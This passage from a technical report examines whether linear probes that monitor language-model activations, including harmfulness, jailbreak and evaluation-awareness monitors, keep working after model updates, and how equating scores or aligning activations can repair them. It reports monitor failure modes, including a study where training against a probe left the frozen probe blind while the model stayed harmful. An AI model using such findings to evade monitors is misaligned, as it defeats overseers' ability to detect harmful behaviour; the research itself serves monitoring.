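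The theorem supports transported probes but not frozen ones, because *M* can be any invertible matrix. Rotating a model's final hidden states by 90° and its readout to match leaves every output the same, but a frozen probe may then read a different feature. Fine-tuned versions start from their parent's coordinates, so their *M* may be close to the identity, but equal outputs don't guarantee that it is.

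Lee and Kondor next ask which probes suit representations whose coordinates are arbitrary in this way. They want a family of probes that any affine change of coordinates maps to itself, so each probe becomes a probe in the same family. They also want the family to be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space of functions, to keep the probe from learning the property by itself. Apart from the family that contains only zero, the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Constants have degree 0, linear probes with an offset have degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of activation entries.

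In a simulation with 20 random changes of coordinates, a full degree-2 probe with transported weights reproduced its old scores to within about one part in a hundred billion. A probe restricted to 50 chosen squares and products did far worse than predicting the average. Linear probes that use only a few neurons have the same weakness, because a rotation spreads those neurons' contents over all the others.

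The result depends on how "shallow" is defined. Small neural networks with ten hidden units also keep their form when the coordinates change, but adding two of them can require twenty units, so they don't form a linear space and the theorem excludes them. Linear probes are stable under these changes but not always sufficient. When Lee and Kondor tested probes on whether two features agree, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, no better than guessing, while a degree-2 probe scored 100%.

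Another of Lee and Kondor's theorems requires a match only in the part of activation space that affects probe scores. The scores from a bank of 11 probes depend on at most 11 dimensions of a 3,584-dimensional activation, so at least 3,573 dimensions can change without affecting any score. Lee and Kondor treat two activations as equivalent if every probe in the bank gives them the same score, and call the resulting space the probe-visible quotient. If the banks of two models can produce the same set of scores across all inputs, the two quotients are the same space in different coordinates. They also use this result to move safety probes between model families, with mixed success.

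In the derivation above, this means that *r*(*x*) may be large as long as it doesn't affect the transported probes' scores. For a single probe, though, the theorem adds little. The visible space then has one dimension, the score itself, and the theorem assumes that both models can produce the same scores, which is what a researcher would be trying to establish.

### Versions that behave differently

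Developers usually compare versions because their outputs differ, and Lee and Kondor give an approximate theorem for this case. If the two models' lists of logits differ by a typical distance ε, a linear map matches their final hidden states to within ε/σ, where σ measures how strongly the readout responds in its least sensitive direction. With ε = 5 and σ = 10, the error is at most 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 10, which is too loose to be useful because it equals the full length of the activation in the earlier worked example.

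Closeness in probabilities guarantees even less. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost identical output probabilities while no linear map comes close to relating their representations. Suppose one model gives three candidate tokens logits of 20, 5 and 0, and another gives them 20, 0 and 5. Both assign the first token a probability above 99.9999%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 0.0000015, although the other two tokens' logits each differ by 5 between the models. The logits of unlikely tokens carry information about the hidden state that the probabilities barely reflect.

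Nielsen and colleagues also found that some trained image classifiers with similarly good performance had substantially different representations. In their simulations, wider networks tended to have more similar representations. They define a distance based on log-probabilities that limits how different two representations can be, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so it is loose for a language model. Similar benchmark results are therefore poor evidence that a probe will transfer. Agreement across all the logits, including those of unlikely tokens, would be better evidence.

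The restriction to the last layer may matter more than the difference in outputs. Most probes read earlier layers, and Tsatsos's best probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were at layers 12 to 23 of 32. Lee and Kondor leave those layers as an open problem and suggest that representations there may have only approximate symmetries, or richer ones than affine maps. Two models could reach the same final state by different steps, and one might compute at layer 10 what the other computes at layer 25.

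In the setting of the theorem, every direction in the final hidden state affects some logit, so a linearly readable property can't be stored there without affecting the model's outputs. A middle layer can hold such a property without affecting the outputs, because later layers may discard it. Two models with identical outputs could therefore differ in whether their middle layers represent that the input is a test. Researchers build probes largely to find properties that a model represents but that don't appear in its outputs, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such properties in the layers where researchers usually look.

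### Activation length

Every probe score scales with the length, or norm, of the activation. If an update lengthens all activations by the same factor, the condition for equating still holds. The condition fails if the factor varies between prompts, even when no activation changes direction, because no single matrix *M* can then describe the change.

Scaling each activation to length 1 before probing would remove this problem, provided the length carries no information about the property. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether it does on seven models, with datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They trained separate probes on the raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes on raw activations were 81.6% to 92.5% accurate across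 the four datasets. Scaling to length 1 lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while the length-only probes scored 47.9% to 53.8%, close to chance. The other models showed the same pattern.

For these concepts, then, the information is in the activation's direction. But accuracy shows only that a probe can still separate two classes, not that its scores stay at the same level. Nobody has repeated the test for evaluation awareness. An activation's length also affects how well the model works. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed activations strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer reduced the model's perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8, meaning it predicted the text better, with little effect on the concept.

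Activation length varies much more in some architectures than in others. Three-quarters of the way through the network, the length at the last prompt token has a standard deviation of 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. The prompt from the start of this report has an average activation length of 10, a cosine of 0.2 and an offset of −0.8. If the standard deviation is 8% of the mean, activations one standard deviation shorter and longer than average score 1.04 and 1.36. If it is 53%, they score about 0.14 and 2.26, even though they point in the same direction.

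Length can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) studied 17 models under steering, which adds a concept's direction to a model's activations. When the steering coefficient was fixed in raw units, larger Qwen3 models appeared easier to steer. But the same coefficient added a vector whose length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation length across these models, with no steady relation to size.

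The researchers then set the dose as a fraction of the activation length, and chose the layer and strength for each model on separate concepts. The effect now grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so there was no longer clear evidence of a trend, though a moderate one remains possible. Units weren't the only cause of the earlier trend, since changing the measure of success or the way of choosing the layer and strength also removed it. A probe that reads raw activations has the same problem with units.

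If an update adds the same vector *c* to every activation, the raw scores all shift equally and equating can correct them. But scaling the activations to length 1 makes the shift depend on the prompt, because adding *c* changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting each version's average activation before scaling, but that also removes any real rise in the average.

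### Partial invariance and the missing zero

A common scale can rest on partial invariance, where some items keep their parameters, such as loadings and intercepts, and the rest may differ. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) explains this and compares mood ratings from Minnesota and China. A bank of ten probes could work the same way if, say, four of them kept their parameters after the update.

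A single probe offers no such help. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) presents a method for single-question questionnaires, but the method can't distinguish a change in how sharply the question discriminates from a change in the spread of the responses. The paper advises against using it when a longer questionnaire is available.

With at least three probes, the loadings can be calculated from the probes' covariances. If the prompts' true levels have a standard deviation of 1 and the probes' noise is unrelated, the covariance of two probes is the product of their loadings. Covariances of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30 then imply loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Probes that read the same activations usually share some noise, which would distort these figures. If all three covariances are 1.44 times as large in the new version, either every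 loading has grown by a factor of 1.2 or the prompts' true levels have spread out by that factor. The loadings keep their proportions in both cases, but the covariances alone can't establish whether their sizes changed.

Intercepts have the same problem. Bechger and Maris point out that test data determine only the relative difficulties of items. If three of four probes with equal loadings rise by 0.8 after an update and the fourth rises by 0.3, we can't tell from the data whether the fourth drifted or the other three did, just as with anchor prompts.

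In the previous section, probes with different loadings could distinguish a rise in the property from a shift common to all their offsets, because only the rise moves each score in proportion to the probe's loading. But shifting every activation along *d* also moves the scores in this way, so adding more probes can't distinguish that shift from a rise, however varied their loadings are. Suppose an update adds 0.8*d* to every activation for some unrelated reason. Each probe's intercept, *w* · *m* + *b*, then rises by 0.8 times *w* · *d*, which is 0.8 times its loading. A real rise of 0.8 in the property would have exactly the same effect on every probe and on the activations themselves.

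Researchers can use anchor prompts to detect changes in the intercept and loading, because the prompts' known true levels are information that isn't in the activations. If a researcher knows that a prompt's true level is zero in both versions, any systematic change in the scores of such prompts is a change in the intercept. A second set of anchors at a different known level would also determine the loading.

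Using the scores themselves to pick the anchors is circular, because judging whether a prompt has drifted requires a common scale, and the common scale requires anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which compares model safety in ten languages and has the same problem, tests its selection method on simulated data in which a known share of the prompts drifts. The simulated data has the same dimensions as the real data, 61 model configurations and 315 prompts. Researchers could test a selection method for probes similarly by adding known vectors to stored activations. However, the true anchors in the paper's simulation had no drift in any language, so it did not cover drift that all the anchors share.

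## What model updates do to an unchanged probe

Several researchers have applied frozen probes to models before and after real updates, which provides some evidence on how often the conditions for equating hold. The probes fail in three ways, and converting the scores can fix only one of them.

In a level shift, the scores move or stretch but the prompts stay in the same order. In a loss of order, the frozen probe ranks prompts worse than before, but a refitted probe ranks them as well as the frozen probe did before the update. The model still represents the property, but the frozen probe's weights no longer match that representation. In a loss of information, even a refitted probe ranks prompts worse. Researchers can distinguish these failures by measuring the AUROC of the frozen and refitted probes on the new version.

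| Failure | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | Unchanged | Unchanged | A new threshold or a score conversion |
| Loss of order | Falls | Unchanged | A refit, or realignment of the activations |
| Loss of information | Falls | Falls | Nothing that reads the same activations linearly |

One update can cause all three at once, in which case equating corrects only the level shift.

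### Stable AUROC, more false alarms

Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, in which the base was fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which contrasts questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training.

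The probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. On the eight successors, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. Distillation produced turns of 30° to 35° and AUROC changes of −0.011 to +0.010, while the two smallest turns, both 17°, came with changes of +0.006 and +0.027.

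Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation turned these by similar angles, so the turn was not specific to safety. If the turn had been the only cause of loss and the two classes had formed equal round clouds, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the score.

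The probes also ranked prompts about as well on the distilled models as on the base models in OR-Bench, which Tsatsos used only for testing. AUROC for separating toxic prompts from benign prompts that sound harmful changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. But at the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

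The level of the scores changed but their order largely held, as when one exam form is easier than another. Equating was designed for this situation. For example, the Llama base model's probe flags 35% of the alarming but benign prompts and 59% of the toxic ones. If distillation raised every score by half a standard deviation, and the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the probe would flag about 55% and 77%, with the same AUROC as before. Subtracting half a standard deviation from every score would restore both original rates.

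The correction is also safe in this case, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model. The published rates don't show whether the score distribution moved up, spread out or changed shape. A developer would need the scores themselves to choose between mean, linear and equipercentile equating.

A stable AUROC is only limited support for equating, because AUROC compares only prompts from different classes. Suppose two benign prompts score −1 and 0 and two harmful ones score 1 and 2. After an update, the two benign prompts swap scores, and so do the two harmful ones. AUROC is still 1, but no increasing conversion can give the four prompts their old scores back. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the same prompts as before, but a researcher who reads individual scores would be misled about all four. That researcher should also check how well the old and new scores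 correlate within each class.

Tsatsos found that a threshold set on XSTest fails on OR-Bench. This is a separate problem because it occurs within a single model. Converting a distilled model's scores to the base model's scale would at best reproduce the base model's behaviour, including its false alarms and the threshold's failure on OR-Bench.

Even for a level shift, a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a new threshold will work well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applies frozen harmfulness probes to models whose safety training an attacker has compromised by fine-tuning them on a few examples. Across four depths and three attack runs, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompts. At the original threshold, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.848.

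Resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, changed the accuracy range to 0.595–0.850, which improved the worst case only slightly. Half the test prompts were harmful and half were benign, so an accuracy of 0.595 at about that false-alarm rate means the probe caught only about a quarter of the harmful ones. For the updates that Shire and Kim studied, by contrast, a new threshold was enough to restore the intended false-alarm rate.

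### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan tested a wider range of updates on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five of the twelve updates were types of quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained three LoRA adapters on each model, for general instructions, safety and privacy, and tested each both as a separate component and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

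The probes monitored four properties at six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different samples of the data. Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available, so 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations, or cells, remained.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
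| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Nearly all the probes survived quantization, which is meant to preserve what the model computes, but fine-tuning is meant to change the model and damaged almost half of them. It damaged nearly the same cells whether the adapters were separate or merged, so the damage comes from the change to the model, not from how the developer serves it.

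These percentages rest on less evidence than the number of cells suggests, because the 2,520 cells come from 21 updated models, and the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters. Duan calculated the confidence interval of 40% to 47% for separate LoRA adapters as if the cells were independent, so it is too narrow. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a typical fall of 0.037. The higher figure for QLoRA is hard to interpret because it covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average three kinds of adapter.

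The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The figures for each property cover all twelve updates.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
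| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe request, from XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

Large falls in AUROC are seven times as frequent for personal information as for unsafe requests. Part of this difference arises because AUROC is compressed near 1. If two equally spread normal classes lose a fifth of their separation, an AUROC of 0.848 drops by about 0.053, enough to count as a large fall, but an AUROC of 0.993 drops by only about 0.018. Converting the medians in the table to separation gives losses of roughly 31% for personal information, 12% for both harmful requests and high-stakes situations, and 8% for unsafe requests. The ranking is similar, but the largest loss is about four times the smallest.

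The last column shows losses that mostly don't show up in AUROC. The probe for high-stakes situations lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of positive examples it caught fell by 11.7 percentage points. Holding the false-alarm rate at 1% already means setting a new threshold for each model, so the drop occurs because the probe ranks the highest-scoring prompts less accurately, which equating can't fix.

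Most of the damage was nonetheless to how the old probes ranked examples, while the information remained in the activations. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations, and the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Realigning the activations without labels also repaired the old probes. A successful refit shows that the labels are still predictable from the activations, though the new probe may rely on a different cue, such as the wording of the prompts.

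Training a model against a probe can also make the frozen copy of that probe uninformative. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this training drove the frozen probe's loss to zero while the model stayed harmful, though newly fitted probes could still detect the harmfulness.

Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated model. For a type of update missing from the training data, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. A developer could use such predictions to decide which probes to recheck first, but not as a substitute for rechecking.

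Duan's results look much worse than Tsatsos's, but the two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's probe for unsafe requests uses XSTest, as Tsatsos's probes do, and it was the most stable of the four. Tsatsos might have found larger losses with a probe for personal information. The two studies' probes also read activations at different positions in the prompt.

### Text positions and the answer position

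In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six base models and their post-trained versions read German texts and judge whether a person or an AI had written each one. Laubrock trained a probe at every layer of each version and applied it to the other version of the same model. The study compared probes that read the average activation over the text with probes that read the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

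Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately, which removes shifts and changes of scale in each entry. The test therefore mainly measures how the probe orders examples. It used *d*′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations.

At the text positions, the transferred probes lost on average at most 0.15 in *d*′ at any depth. Many of the probes were at the highest *d*′ that the number of texts allowed, where a loss is hard to see. But for short chat messages, where the probes were below that limit, the largest loss in any model was only 0.16.

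At the answer position, the loss in *d*′ grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the layers, depending on the set of texts. For normally distributed scores, a fall in *d*′ from 2.5 to 1.5 lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.86. Post-training therefore changed how the models prepared an answer much more than how they represented the text.

This may explain part of the difference between Duan and Tsatsos. Duan reads a single token at the end of a chat-format prompt, just before the answer begins, while Tsatsos averages eight tokens that are part of the text. Neither study compared the two positions directly. But in a small check on 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, which fits the same pattern.

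Refitted probes at the answer position also did worse after post-training in four of Laubrock's six model families, on at least one set of texts. The largest fall in *d*′ was 0.90, for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on textbook summaries. Some information at that position was therefore lost, or at least became harder to read with a linear probe. Probes at the text positions still worked, so a failed refit at one position doesn't show that the model no longer represents the property anywhere.

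### When a refit does not restore the loss

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning. Each prompt assigns a task to each of several names, adds distracting text and then asks for the task assigned to one of them. The probe predicts that task from the activation at the end of the prompt. While a model was being trained with a reward for writing code, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost.

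Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these figures don't separate rotation from loss of information. Accuracy depends on the level of the scores as well as their order, because the probe picks the task with the highest score. If an update raises the scores of one task relative to the others, accuracy falls even when the probe ranks prompts correctly for each task. Part of the 0.078 could therefore be a level shift that a separate correction for each task would fix. The remaining 0.072 may be information that the model has lost, or that it now stores in another layer or in a form a linear probe can't read. In another analysis of code-reward training in the same paper, the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend across five checkpoints, so the evidence for a loss of information is weak.

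Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In an early run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints that other researchers had trained from his base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. He left them out of the main study because they had changed too little for him to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

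Pretraining changes a model over a much longer period. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early pretraining checkpoints and applied them to later ones. Each probe predicts from the activations whether the checkpoint will answer a question correctly, which is much quicker than generating and marking the answers. The probes that transferred well were small neural networks that read activations from every layer. A linear probe averaged an AUROC of only 0.58 even on the checkpoint it was trained on.

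A neural-network probe trained on OLMo 3 at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the final one. The AUROC of a different design, which adapts the language model's weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. Some probes can therefore remain effective through most of pretraining, but no one has shown this for the simple linear probes used as monitors.

For several of these updates, we can split the frozen probe's drop in performance into the part a refit restores and the part that remains. In the table, a negative remainder means the refitted probe did better on the new version than the original probe did on the old one. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give AUROC.

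| Update | Old version | Frozen probe, new version | Refitted probe, new version | Restored by refit | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled (Tsatsos) | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.033 | −0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat version (Tsatsos) | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.025 | −0.052 |
| OLMo 3, steps 200,000 to 1,400,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.030 | −0.007 |
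| Apertus, steps 400,000 to 2,627,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.043 | −0.005 |
| Code-reward training (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.792 | 0.078 | 0.072 |

Only the last update left a positive loss after the refit. The Qwen row shows why the frozen probe's AUROC is not enough on its own. It rose by 0.027, but a refitted probe did better by a further 0.025. The new version separated safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than the old one did, which partly hid a loss of ranking accuracy in the frozen probe. The refitted probe beat the frozen one by 0.006 to 0.033 in all eight of Tsatsos's successor models.

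### A real change in level

In most of these studies, nobody knows how much the average reading should have changed. Liu and colleagues could measure this because their probes predict the model's success rate, which can be checked. They damaged an OLMo 3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, then compared the predicted and actual success rates on six benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Actual success rate | Predicted success rate | AUROC of the probe |
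|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.789 |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.776 |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.760 |

With more noise, the actual success rate fell by about 21 percentage points, but the rate predicted by the probe fell by only 6. AUROC hardly changed, so it barely reflected this discrepancy.

In both this experiment and Tsatsos's, the prompts stayed in largely the same order while the overall level of their scores shifted. But unlike harmfulness, success depends on the model as well as the question, so equating the two versions on the same questions would remove even the 6 points of decline that the probe detected.

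## Aligning activations before the probe is applied

Equating adjusts a probe's scores, so it can't help once an update has changed the order in which the probe ranks prompts. The alternative is to convert the new version's activations, before computing a score, into a form that works with the old probe. If the researcher knows exactly how the update moved the activations, this conversion recovers every old score, as in the 30° rotation example. In practice, the researcher must either estimate the movement from examples or describe the activations in terms that the movement doesn't affect.

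### A map from new activations to old ones

The most direct method estimates the movement from pairs. The researcher runs a set of prompts through both versions and records the activations at the layer the probe reads. Each prompt supplies one pair, *h*_A from the old version and *h*_B from the new one. The researcher then looks for a matrix *T* that brings *T* *h*_B as close as possible to *h*_A across all the pairs, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activation:

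*s* = *w* · (*T* *h*_B) + *b*

The prompts need no labels because the old activations are the targets. The map doesn't depend on the property being probed, so one map can be used for every probe at that layer.

Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, and tested the frozen probes on prompts not used in the fitting. Of 216 cells, 111 had lost enough AUROC to need repair, and the map repaired all of them. The probes for personal information needed repair most often, in 51 of 54 cells. Their AUROC was 0.855 before the update and fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. The probes for harmful requests also returned to their original level.

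Duan ran one control that shuffled the pairs, so that each old activation was matched with the new activation of a different prompt, and another that replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. Both made the probes much worse than using no map, so the repair depends on matching old and new activations from the same prompt.

Duan uses a lenient definition of repair, counting a cell as repaired if the probe regains half of the AUROC it lost or ends above 0.70. The recoveries for personal information and harmful requests went well beyond that. Duan also had three more demanding repairs available, including recalibration of the scores, but needed none of them. Recalibration is the closest of these to equating, but the fact that it wasn't needed means little, because rescaling scores can't restore lost AUROC.

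### What a fitted map does to the scale

AUROC doesn't measure whether the mapped scores are at the right level, but a researcher can partly work this out with algebra if the map is fitted by least squares and includes a constant. Least squares predicts each entry of the old activation separately, so combining the predicted entries with the weights *w* gives the same number as predicting the old probe score directly. Aligning the activations and applying the frozen probe is therefore equivalent to training a new linear probe on the new version to reproduce the old version's scores.

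On the prompts used for fitting, the mapped scores therefore have exactly the same mean as the old ones. Their spread is too small because the mapping is a regression, which the symmetry requirement rules out as an equating method. If the mapped and old scores correlate at 0.9, the mapped scores have 0.9 times the old standard deviation. With normally distributed scores, a threshold that used to flag 1% of benign prompts would then flag about 0.5%. A linear conversion of the mapped scores would correct this.

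Forcing the means to match brings back the identification problem, because the map subtracts any real rise that all the prompts share, as mean equating would. But a map can remove much more than equating. Suppose half the alignment prompts are coding tasks and half are ordinary chat, and the new version really does represent the coding tasks as 1.6 more test-like and the chat as no different.

| Average change in score | Coding | Chat | Difference |
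|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| After mean equating | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| After a least-squares map | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equating hides the average rise in scores but keeps the difference between code and chat prompts. A map fitted by least squares usually removes that difference too. This is because a linear function of the activations can usually separate code from chat, and when it can, the map's average error is zero within each group. The map's conversion can therefore depend on what the prompt is about, whereas an equating function uses only the size of the score.

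This matters even for properties of the input. If a new version has learned to recognise harmful requests written in code, a map fitted on enough of those requests would lower their scores again and hide the improvement, whereas equating would preserve it.

### Matching only the directions that probes read

Lee and Kondor restrict the map to the part of activation space that affects a bank of probes. They train 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and stack the weights into an 11 × 3,584 matrix. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, turns the rows into perpendicular directions. They drop any direction less than a thousandth as strong as the strongest, which removes near-duplicates. Each activation then reduces to at most 11 coordinates.

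Next, they run unlabelled texts through both models and fit a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) that predicts the 11 coordinates from the other model's activations. Each probe then computes its score from the predicted coordinates. The two models can have different widths, so the method works between Qwen and Mistral, whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token.

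| AUROC for | Qwen-7B (original) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The last column is a control, an untrained Qwen-7B network. Most of the probes transfer well to Mistral, but the one for jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) does not. When Lee and Kondor removed that probe from the bank and rebuilt its weights from the directions of the other ten, its AUROC on Mistral rose to 0.922. The original probe's poor transfer seems to have come from the part of its weights that no other probe shared.

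The alignment texts have to involve the property the probe measures. With movie reviews alone, the transfer from Qwen-7B to Qwen-3B gave an AUROC of 0.966 for sentiment but 0.596 for toxicity and 0.523 for jailbreaking. Conversations from a toxicity dataset raised toxicity to 0.902 and jailbreaking to 0.941. The method also needs many texts. Average AUROC over the five properties was 0.734 with 100 pairs, 0.755 with 5,000 and 0.864 with 76,000, although the largest set contained only about 21,000 different texts.

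The restriction doesn't affect the score of a probe already in the bank. Predicting the coordinates and then combining them gives the same score as predicting the full activation, by the same algebra as before, and Lee and Kondor's results for the two methods are identical. The restriction can affect a probe added later, because its weights may point partly outside the bank's directions and the method discards that part.

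The in-span fraction measures how much of the probe survives. If *Q* is the matrix whose rows are the bank's perpendicular directions, each of length 1, the fraction is

ISF = |*Qw*|² / |*w*|²

If a probe's weight vector lies at 60° to the bank's space, the fraction of its squared length within that space is cos² 60°, or 0.25. In a simulation, the restricted method's accuracy fell from 99% when this fraction was 1 to 83% at 0.75, 67% at 0.25 and 51% at 0. The accuracy of an unrestricted map stayed at about 99% throughout.

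The fraction requires no labels and no access to the new model, so a developer can calculate it before transferring anything. Lee and Kondor recommend withholding a transferred probe when the fraction is very low, with 0.05 as their cut-off. They call it a silent failure when a probe falls below the cut-off but an unrestricted map still transfers it successfully, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. They found five silent failures among 21 properties with the 11-probe bank, and eight with a five-probe bank.

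The name is misleading, because these probes worked. For privacy violations, with a fraction of 0.014, the unrestricted map gave an AUROC of 0.929 on Mistral, while the restricted one gave 0.677. But the developer had no sign in advance that the transfer would succeed. Above the cut-off, the restricted map's AUROC was also lower than the unrestricted map's, by an average of 0.011 to 0.027 with 11 probes in the bank and 0.043 to 0.066 with five.

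The warning isn't very precise either. Across 18 properties, the fraction correlated with AUROC on the new models at 0.74 to 0.80. But 11 of the 18 were in the bank, where the fraction is about 1, so the correlation largely reflects the gap between properties inside and outside the bank. When Lee and Kondor removed one probe at a time from a 13-probe bank, the jailbreaking probe had a fraction of 0.16 and still reached an AUROC of 0.927 on Mistral, while the privacy probe had a slightly higher fraction, 0.21, and scored 0.470, no better than guessing. A low fraction is a reason to collect some labels before relying on the probe.

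One of their experiments applies a threshold from one model to another, which comes closer to testing levels. The target model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the system chose the one with the lowest risk score from the transferred probes. It refused if all eight scores exceeded a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful examples on the original model. Harmful compliance fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral, while refusals of benign prompts rose from almost none to 6% and 5%, respectively. The threshold was evidently not wildly wrong, but much of the benefit may come from ranking the eight answers, which needs no common scale, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the threshold still catches 90% of harmful examples.

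Lee and Kondor also subtract each model's average training activation before the regression, which removes any real difference between the averages as well.

### Angles to shared reference examples

A third approach needs no fitted map. Moschella and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for other kinds of neural network, and Bakker and Louizos apply it to language-model probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They choose a few hundred reference examples, run them through each model and store the activations. They then describe every new input by its angle to each reference example *a*ᵢ:

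*r*ᵢ(*x*) = arccos( *h*(*x*) · *h*(*a*ᵢ) / (|*h*(*x*)| |*h*(*a*ᵢ)|) )

With 300 reference examples, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width. A probe trained on lists from one model can therefore score lists from another. To avoid choosing a layer, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this vector has 131,072 entries.

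Rotating all the activations together, or lengthening them all by the same factor, leaves the angles between them unchanged, but shifting them all or stretching one direction more than another can change the angles. For example, the activations (2, −1) and (1, 1) are 72° apart, but after an update that adds (1, 0) to both, they are 45° apart. The theorem about models with identical outputs allows such shifts and stretches, so even two models that behave identically can have different angles between their activations.

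Bakker and Louizos tested the method on a pool of six models, with a separate pool of four for mathematics. For each target model, they took probes from the other models in its pool and selected the one that had worked best on the remaining labelled models. The table gives shares of the AUROC above 0.5, and its last column averages over all available probes instead of selecting one.

| What the probe predicts | Probe from the same model | Selected probe from another model | Share kept | Share kept without selection |
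|---|---|---|---|---|
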